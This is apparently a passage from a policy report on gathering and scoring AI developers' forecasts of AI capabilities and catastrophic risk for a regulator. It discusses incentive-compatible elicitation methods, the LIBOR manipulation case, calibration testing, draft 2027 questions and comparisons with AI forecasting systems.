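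The damage is greater when each developer forecasts its own model and the organiser calculates the chance that at least one passes. If the developer at 60% reports 0%, the chance calculated assuming independence falls from 75% to 38%, and the guaranteed minimum from 60% to 20%.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin published a theorem showing that people gain nothing by lying when a group uses the median, provided that each person has a preferred outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. People sometimes overlook this condition and say that the median makes lying pointless in general. Suppose three housemates want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 23 degrees and agree to use the median, 20. The one who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the median would still be 20. Asking for less than 20 would only make the room colder. So all three can safely state the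 temperature they want.

The theorem gives developers a reason to report their preferences honestly, not their beliefs. A developer that believes 60% but wants the published figure to be as low as possible prefers 0%, so the theorem gives it no reason to report 60%. The median helps only when a developer wants the published figure to match its own belief. Such a developer gains nothing by exaggerating if the median is used, but if the mean is used and it believes 60%, it would report 100%, which raises the mean from 17.5% to 24.2%. Strictly, the result applies to an odd number of answers, or to a rule that picks one of the two middle answers instead of averaging them.

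### Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

A Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Some questions resolve only after decades, and a forecast of what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts never resolves. Catastrophes add another problem, which Lehmann illustrates with a firm at risk of bankruptcy. If an adviser is paid only when the firm survives, the adviser maximises expected pay by reporting a bankruptcy risk of zero. Similarly, forecasters can't expect to collect a reward for correctly predicting the end of civilisation, so they have an incentive to understate that risk.

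Researchers have proposed more than 25 methods that instead score respondents against one another, including reciprocal scoring, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum.

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters into separate groups and scores them on how well they predict the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea by asking 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One randomly assigned group expected a Brier score based on the actual outcomes, another expected a score for predicting a panel of superforecasters, and a control group expected no score. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians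 were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring was about as good as scoring against the truth. On a measure that included the forecasters' ranges, it did slightly worse than scoring against the truth but still better than no scoring.

Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of the method. The participants were predicting the answers of known experts, and probably assumed the experts would be nearly right. Two groups of equals who predict each other's answers have less reason to treat those answers as the truth.

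Karger and colleagues use an example to show how the method can fail. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three expect the same answer, none of them gains by changing it, even if that answer is zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to win the prize.

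The biggest problem for developers is private information. Suppose the organiser puts developers that believe 2%, 8% and 60% in one group and developers that believe 5%, 10% and 20% in the other, whose median is therefore 10%. The developer at 60% has an unreleased model that nobody else knows about, so it scores best by predicting 10% and keeping quiet. If it reports its belief, its penalty is the squared difference between 60% and 10%, or 0.25. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a certain fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. For a group of three developers it is 73%, and another company's secret test results are harder to find than an article in a foreign language.

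The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk used a form of reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts and didn't directly reward their own. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but according to Hadshar and the institute, this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. The same would be true of developers whose staff used to work together.

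Peer prediction assumes that people who observe the same thing form related impressions. Lehmann's example is a journal where 20% of submitted papers are good. A reviewer likes a good paper 40% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If one reviewer likes a paper, it has a 50% chance of being good, and a second reviewer has a 25% chance of liking it. If the first reviewer dislikes it, the second has a 14% chance of liking it. The editor asks the first reviewer only whether they like the paper, converts the answer into a forecast of 25% or 14%, and uses the Brier score to grade that forecast against the second reviewer's verdict. If the second reviewer is honest, the first gets the best expected score by being honest too.

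But the reviewers can get a much better score by agreeing to reject everything. The editor's conversion then always gives 14%, no reviewer ever recommends a paper, and the score is 0.02. Honest reviewers can expect an average of 0.13, and lower is better. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, participants who played a simple version repeatedly soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a group with fixed pay was more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and being honest took no effort. But developers would also play repeatedly, and they already meet in the Taskforce.

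*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) derives the largest group that can't gain by colluding in peer prediction. If larger groups can collude, honest reporting is no longer stable. A pool of 5 to 15 companies is small enough that all of them could coordinate. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) considers methods in which the organiser doesn't know what respondents believed at the start. It proves that, for a large class of these methods, honest reporting can't earn respondents strictly more than agreeing to swap labels, such as saying "safe" for "dangerous" and the reverse.

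In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose they are asked whether a model will pass the network test by 2040, and they predict on average that 25% will say "yes", but 40% do.用"Yes" then scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and "no" scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. People usually predict a higher share for their own view than others predict for it, so they should expect their honest answer to earn the bonus.

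The original version needs many respondents, because with six developers each answer changes the share by 17 percentage points. Later versions work with two or three people but are harder to explain. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't suit probabilities well. Respondents can collude here too. The scores can also be absurd. In one study of energy prices that Lehmann reviews, experts who predicted a price rise of 11–25%, or of 51% or more, would have scored well, but those who predicted 26–50% would have scored badly.

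Most tests of the truth serum have tested whether people answer more honestly when told that honesty will earn them the most, without being told why. They often do. In one experiment, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity, or 47% if they were told that the scoring rewarded honesty. People who were giving away real money gave 44%. In another study, however, the message made only women and inexperienced participants more honest. A developer's lawyers would ask to see the scoring formula, and would discover that honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too.

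A fourth method, choice-matching, links a question that can't be resolved soon to one that can. Respondents who give the same long-term answer form a group, and each respondent's score depends partly on how well the whole group predicts the short-term question. For AI, the long-term question could be about catastrophe by 2100 and the short-term one about a capability next year. Someone who expects rapid progress then gains by giving the same long-term answer as others who expect it. But this works only if respondents see a clear link between the two questions. When researchers in Warsaw paired support for solar panels with donations for reforestation, only 54% of respondents expected the two to go together, and 25% expected the opposite. Another limitation is that six developers would form groups of only one or two.

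Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is still too weak to recommend using them in policy or business. A deeper objection for developers is that the methods assume respondents care only about their reward and not about what the organiser does with the answers, which is untrue of companies whose regulator will read the result. Asking without offering a reward often works well in Lehmann's review, and it is the better choice for the long-term questions. The organiser could still ask each developer to predict the group's median in a separate, unscored question. A company that answers 5% but expects its rivals to answer 40% should explain the difference.

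### What happened with LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) shows what can happen when companies supply the numbers for an average in which they have a stake. It was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Loans, mortgages and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow. The panels ranged from eighteen banks for the US dollar to six for the Danish krone, according to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013).

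The British Bankers' Association, the trade body in charge, left out the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. This trimmed mean made manipulation harder but not impossible. Suppose eight banks submit 3.00%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.14%. The middle four average 3.07%. The bank at 3.12% is left out, but it can still lower the rate to 3.05% by submitting 2.90%, which moves 3.02% into the middle four and 3.10% out. On £10 billion of three-month loans, the difference in interest is £500,000.

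The banks cheated for two reasons. Traders whose profits depended on the rate asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them up or down. During the financial crisis, banks also submitted low figures because the association published each estimate with the bank's name, and a high one would have suggested that other banks no longer trusted that bank. In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million, and they later fined other banks too.

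Anonymity would have helped with only one of these motives. A bank that wanted to look healthy would have had no reason to lie if nobody could see its estimate, but a trader who wanted a lower average would have had just as much reason to lie and less chance of being caught. Similarly, hiding developers' names should help if a company fears embarrassment, but not if it wants the published figure to be low.

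In September 2012 Martin Wheatley of the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, completed a review of LIBOR for the government. The Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published* called for taking LIBOR away from the association and requiring banks to support their estimates with evidence of relevant transactions. The review kept the panels of banks but recommended regulating their submissions by law, with criminal and civil penalties, according to Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR* (2012). It also recommended waiting three months before publishing individual estimates and phasing out currencies and loan periods with too few transactions to check the estimates, according to Mondaq's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR*. The UK government accepted all the recommendations.

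The reforms didn't save LIBOR. Banks had been lending to one another much less since the crisis, so even honest estimates were often based on few actual loans. Regulators moved the markets to rates based on actual transactions, and the last LIBOR rates ended in September 2024. AI forecasts have no such replacement, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe the way they can observe the interest rate on an overnight loan. So far, though, no trader's bonus depends on the industry estimate. Developers' motives for misreporting are vaguer than the banks' and may be weaker.

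### Economists with and without their names

Surveys of economic forecasters give some idea of how publishing names affects forecasts when nobody is trying to manipulate a rate. The economist Owen Lamont studied forecasts that *Business Week* published under the forecasters' names. As forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate, which suggests that they were partly writing for an audience. Tom Stark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, looked for the same pattern in the bank's anonymous survey and didn't find it.

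The two surveys had different participants, so the difference may not be due to anonymity alone. The results also provide little evidence about fear of a regulator, because no government punishes a bank's economist for predicting a recession. They do suggest that anonymity would reduce the temptation to stand out, which for developers would mean claiming to be further ahead than they are.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

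The most useful remedy is to make an honest high forecast harmless to the developer, because this reduces the motive to lie rather than catching lies afterwards. A written promise from the AI Office not to use the answers for enforcement would help. In the earlier example with a €1 million payment, a company whose honest forecast was 20% would report 0% if it gained €4,000 for each percentage point it took off. If the promise cut that gain to €1,000, the company would report 15%.

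The promise should cover only the forecast, not the facts behind it, because a regulator shouldn't ignore a company that sees a 70% chance of soon having a dangerous model. If a test shows that a model has crossed a risk tier, the company's duties under the Code stay the same, whatever it wrote in the questionnaire. The promise also can't bind courts, investors or regulators outside the EU. It doesn't prevent answers that are too high, and would make them less risky for companies to give.

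The organiser could also require evidence with each answer, as Wheatley did for banks. Suppose a developer gives a 5% chance that it will have a model that passes the network test, which requires success in three of ten attempts. If the developer has to attach its latest result, and that was two out of ten, the organiser will ask why it expects so little progress. But the organiser would then hold the companies' most sensitive test results, so a leak would do more harm than a leak of the forecasts alone. A company can also choose which tests to attach. For questions about catastrophic harm there may be nothing to attach, and dropping those questions, as Wheatley proposed for rates without enough transactions, would remove the ones that matter most. It is better to require evidence only for questions about capabilities.

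An auditor could compare a developer's answer with its behaviour. If a developer reports a 5% chance of reaching its next tier within a year but has already budgeted for that tier's safeguards, the auditor can ask for an explanation. For LIBOR, Wheatley wanted outside auditors to check the firms' systems and controls as well as the published rates, according to The Accountant's *Reinforced audit procedures*. No auditor can check a belief, though, and staff may stop writing down their real estimates if they know an auditor will read them. It is safer to audit the procedure by establishing who gave the separate estimates, when they wrote them down and whether anyone changed the result.

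Anonymous staff surveys would test Coxon's claim directly. The organiser could put the same questions to twenty employees of each developer, without going through management. Suppose a company's official answer is 10% and its staff's median is 30%. The official answer may still be honest, because the people who prepared it may have seen test results that most staff haven't. That explanation becomes less convincing if the staff's median rises to 45% in the next round and the official answer is still 10%. But employees who want a slowdown may answer high, and those who own shares may answer low. The organiser should publish only the combined staff results for all companies, and treat a gap between the staff and official answers at one company as a reason to ask questions.

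Outside panels are the easiest comparison to arrange, but a gap between outsiders and developers can come from either dishonesty or private information. If outsiders say 30% and developers say 10%, the developers may know about an obstacle that the public doesn't. To tell these apart, the organiser could add a few questions that no regulator would act on, such as the price of computing power next year. If the developers agree with the outsiders on those but give lower estimates on every question that could lead to new rules, private information is no longer a good explanation.

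## Checking the forecasts against what happens

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast was good, so the organiser has to collect many outcomes and compare them with the stated probabilities.

### A calibration test with ten forecasts

Suppose ten questions have resolved. The industry estimate was 10% for five of them and 60% for the other five.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
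|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The estimates were too low in both groups. Real forecasts rarely have exactly the same value, so an organiser would put all those between, say, 0 and 20% into one group and compare their average with how often the forecast events happened.

The average Brier score for the ten forecasts is 0.185. It consists of three parts:

calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.025 − 0.090 + 0.250 = 0.185

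The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the error is (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2, or 0.025. Resolution, which is unrelated to resolving a question, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Half of the ten events happened, so both gaps are 30 points and resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so better forecasting can't change it.

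Someone who had said 50% for all ten questions would have had a calibration error of zero but a worse score, 0.25, because their forecasts didn't distinguish between the events. Scores for rare events can also look deceptively good. If one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.01 without knowing anything.

Ten forecasts are too few to show that the developers were badly calibrated. Even if the five 10% forecasts were exactly right and the events were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the events happened. Under the same assumptions, there would be a 34% chance that at least four of the five events forecast at 60% happened.

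### How many questions a convincing test needs

Suppose developers give every event a 5% chance, but such events really happen 10% of the time. The organiser wants a test that wrongly faults well-calibrated developers at most 5% of the time and catches the error 80% of the time. The usual normal approximation gives the number of questions:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

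The organiser would then expect seven or eight events if the forecasts were right and fifteen if they weren't. Asking about four risks twice a year gives eight questions a year, so the test would take about nineteen years. The approximation somewhat underestimates the number of questions needed when events are rare.

Large errors show up much sooner. If events forecast at 5% happened 30% of the time, 14 questions would be enough to detect the error. But the worst harms may have probabilities far below 5%. Telling a true rate of 0.2% from a forecast of 0.1% would take about 8,000 questions, or about a thousand years at eight questions a year.

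These calculations assume that the questions are independent. But one advance in training could make models better at hacking, biology and persuasion in the same half-year, so several questions could resolve as "yes" for the same reason. If the eight outcomes in each year have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they contain about as much information as 2.6 independent outcomes, and the nineteen years become 58.

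Repeating a question can also make it look as if there is more evidence than there is. If the January and July rounds both ask about the end of the same year, there are only four outcomes to check the eight forecasts against, and the test takes 37 years even if the outcomes are independent. Adding respondents doesn't solve the problem either. If ten developers answer the same eight questions about the industry, they produce 80 forecasts, but there are still only eight outcomes.

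### Five short-run questions for 2027

The organiser can get outcomes faster by adding questions that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. If each half-yearly round included twenty such questions, 150 would resolve in just under four years, though links between the questions would again make the test take longer.

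These five drafts cover benchmarks, incidents, safeguards, tier crossings and persuasion:

1. By 31 December 2027, will METR have published a time horizon of at least eight hours, at 80% success, for any AI model?
2. During 2027, will a government agency in the EU, the UK or the US publicly say that an AI system carried out most steps of a cyberattack that interrupted electricity, water or hospital care for at least 24 hours?
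3. In October 2027, will the Common Test Laboratory get usable answers to at least half of its 50 secret questions about dangerous biology from at least one signatory's public model, after no more than 40 hours of work on that model?
4. During 2027, will at least one signatory publicly say that one of its models has reached a higher risk tier for loss of control than any of its models had reached by the end of 2026, using the tier definitions in force on 31 December 2026?
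5. By 31 December 2027, will researchers have published a randomised trial with at least 2,000 participants in which talking to an AI model shifted voting intentions by at least five percentage points more than talking to a trained campaigner?

If METR reports an eight-hour horizon, models can fairly reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working day. That would be a reason to expect risks that depend on AI working for long periods without help to arrive sooner, but it would not be evidence that anyone will misuse such a model. A "yes" to the cyber question would show that AI attacks can get past real defences, but a "no" would be less informative because agencies may not know how an attack was carried out or may keep it secret.

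The biology question tests safeguards that developers may rely on when they call a risk acceptable. It covers any one model because an attacker can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. If the laboratory gets past the safeguards, the risk depends much more on what the model knows and how hard it is to turn that knowledge into a weapon.

The tier question would directly test the timelines in developers' frameworks. It is a poorer measure of danger because companies write their own tiers and decide when to announce that a model has reached one. A successful persuasion trial would show that AI manipulation can work better than ordinary campaigning when people agree to listen. It would remain unclear whether such manipulation could swing an election, since most voters don't spend long talking to a chatbot about politics.

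The organiser should ask developers beforehand how each question's result would change their estimates of the larger risk. For example, a developer might put the risk of a biological catastrophe over some period at 15% if the biology question resolves as "yes" and at 5% if it resolves as "no". A single result probably won't settle much, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, one of the best questions participants found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

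### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament lets researchers compare participants' short-run accuracy with their views on catastrophe. From June to October that year, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, according to Williams and the institute. They forecast in four stages, working in teams to refine their estimates and write down their reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy and offered prizes for good explanations.

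AI experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Hadshar and the institute report a median of 12% among 30 AI experts and 2.13% among 88 superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Different expectations about how soon advanced AI will arrive explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The same respondents' medians without that assumption had been 2% and 0.225%, so the ratio between the two groups fell from about nine to six. The disagreement had less effect on priorities, since both groups gave AI the largest share when asked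 how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The forecasters had underestimated AI progress on all four main measures. These included performance on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long texts.

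| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models contributed to all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters were clearly too cautious about AI, but they may have made one big mistake rather than four separate ones.

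The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The experts' better AI forecasts could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid technological progress, but this is a guess because different experts answered the questions in each field.

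Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Using the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Any review of the developers' forecasts should include these two rules as baselines, since they take almost no effort to apply.

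The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so we can't use the results to choose between the 12% and 2.13% estimates. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and risk views are unrelated, because the groups differed little in accuracy and few of the resolved questions concerned AI. More questions resolve in 2030, which may allow a better test.

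### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters also expected too little of AI outside the tournament. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

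LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems. Several earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five was a less dramatic advance than it looks in percentage terms.

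In spring 2026, the experts forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which may also turn out too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

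The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. One forecaster, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue.

In a survey by the organisation Sage, that forecaster had answered four questions about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework. Sage later added the outcomes, which shows that forecasts of tier crossings can be scored. There seems to be no public record of developers scoring such forecasts about their own models.

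Public statements by company leaders are a poor substitute because they are often too vague to score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon", which sets no deadline. The AI Office could start by checking the timelines in developers' unredacted frameworks as their dates pass. It can calculate a Brier score for timelines that include probabilities. For a range without probabilities, such as "January to September 2027", it can record only whether the event fell inside the range.

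### Should the organiser correct later estimates?

If developers keep giving estimates that are too low, the organiser could raise their later answers. A common method, logistic recalibration, changes the log odds of each forecast:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The organiser chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. A positive *a* raises every forecast, and a *b* greater than one extremises them. In the ten-question example, forecasts of 10% should have been 20% and forecasts of 60% should have been 80%, which gives *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 1.07. These values would turn a new industry estimate of 11% into 22%, although the ten outcomes could easily have come from well-calibrated forecasts.

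Recalibration can help when there is more data. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that it improved the average Brier score of AI forecasting systems on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small but statistically significant gain.

A correction also has to be based on forecasts for similar questions. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. A correction that worked for benchmark scores might therefore make forecasts of cyberattacks worse. It would be even harder to justify for catastrophes, which depend on defences and human decisions as well as on what AI can do.

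Developers may also correct their own forecasts, as the machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment seem to have done, and the organiser would then correct the same mistake twice. Or they may adjust their answers to offset the organiser's correction. If the organiser multiplied all odds by 2.6, a company that wanted its answer to count as 10% could submit 4%.

The organiser should therefore leave the industry estimate uncorrected and send developers their scores so they can learn from their mistakes. It could publish a corrected figure separately once it has at least a hundred resolved questions of the same kind, provided the correction has also improved forecasts in later rounds that the organiser didn't use to choose *a* and *b*.

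### Who decides disputed outcomes

One disputed ruling on whether an event happened can outweigh any improvement from recalibration. A 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the event is ruled to have happened and 0.04 if not. Over eight questions, that ruling changes the average score by 0.075, almost five times the improvement from recalibration for the AI systems.

The organiser shouldn't make such rulings alone, because it may want its forecast to look accurate. Developers have an interest in the result, and the AI Office might have to act on it. Asking the forecasters to rule has a similar drawback. LEAP asks its panellists when more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists under a set definition. They are therefore forecasting their own future opinion, which may differ from the facts.

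The answer to one of the 2022 tournament's questions depends on whether one outsider, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. The rule is clear, but he could change his definition or never comment.

A panel of three outside specialists, as in the cyber question drafted earlier, is a better choice. Its members shouldn't see the forecasts before they rule, and they should publish their reasons. Developers could have two weeks to point out factual errors. If the panel splits two to one, the organiser should also publish the score without that question. The panel must follow the question's wording even when the result seems odd, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it ruled that suspending access to models already on the market wasn't a restriction on their initial release. The panel can recommend better wording for the next round, but shouldn't rewrite a question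 after people have answered it.

### Forecasts that prevent the event

A forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose the industry estimate gives a 40% chance that criminals will use a signatory's model in a major cyberattack within a year. The developers read it and strengthen their safeguards, which lowers the chance to 10%. The original forecast now has an expected Brier score of 0.18, worse than the 0.09 expected for a forecast of 10%, even though the warning was useful.

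The developers could try to allow for the effect of publishing their forecast. Suppose the risk would be 50% if nobody published anything, and each percentage point in the published estimate lowers the risk by half a point. A published forecast of 50% would be too high because it would reduce the risk to 25%, but a forecast of 33% would be correct because it would reduce the risk to 33%.

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose developers strengthen their safeguards only if the published estimate is at least 30%, and this cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Any estimate of 30% or more leads to a risk of 10%, and any lower estimate leaves the risk at 40%.

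Conditional questions avoid much of this. The organiser can ask for the probability of the attack if developers keep the safeguards they have on the day of the round, and again if they adopt a specified set of stronger ones. The organiser then scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If the first answer is 40% and the second is 10%, policymakers still get the warning, and the developers don't lose points when someone acts on it.

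But the difference between the two answers isn't necessarily the effect of the safeguards, because developers may add safeguards mainly when they have a particularly dangerous model. Attacks could then be more common with stronger safeguards even if the safeguards work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this difference between conditional and causal forecasts. The organiser could reduce the problem by specifying the model's capabilities in both questions.

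For unconditional questions, the outside panel could mark an event as "possibly prevented", and the organiser could publish the average score with and without that question. The panel should require a document, dated before the deadline, showing that a developer changed its plans because of the estimate. Otherwise, developers could excuse every false alarm by claiming to have prevented the event.

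### Comparing developers with AI forecasters

AI forecasting systems can now serve as a demanding benchmark. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from data series and half from forecasting websites and prediction markets.

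Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with an old result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Dominus raises another problem in *The copier line* (2026). On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, and by 11 August none had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well by staying close to the price, which wouldn't help with a new question about AI risk.

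Live contests also suggest that AI has caught up, or nearly caught up, with the best human forecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In another Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that this lead could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The choice of systems still matters, because a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

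The organiser could give a few of the best AI forecasting systems the same short-run questions, with only public evidence, and seal the systems' answers before the developers reply. If the developers can't beat these systems on questions about their own future models, their forecasts probably don't reflect their private information. Some systems run on models built by the respondents, so the organiser should choose systems that rely on models from several companies.

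Even this comparison takes time. Suppose the developers' Brier score is 0.02 better than the AI systems', and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Confirming the advantage with the same error limits as in the calibration test would take about 350 independent questions. At forty questions a year, that would take nearly nine years.

AI systems are also less proven on conditional questions. In tests about a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 article, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. No human or AI forecaster has a track record on catastrophes by 2100.
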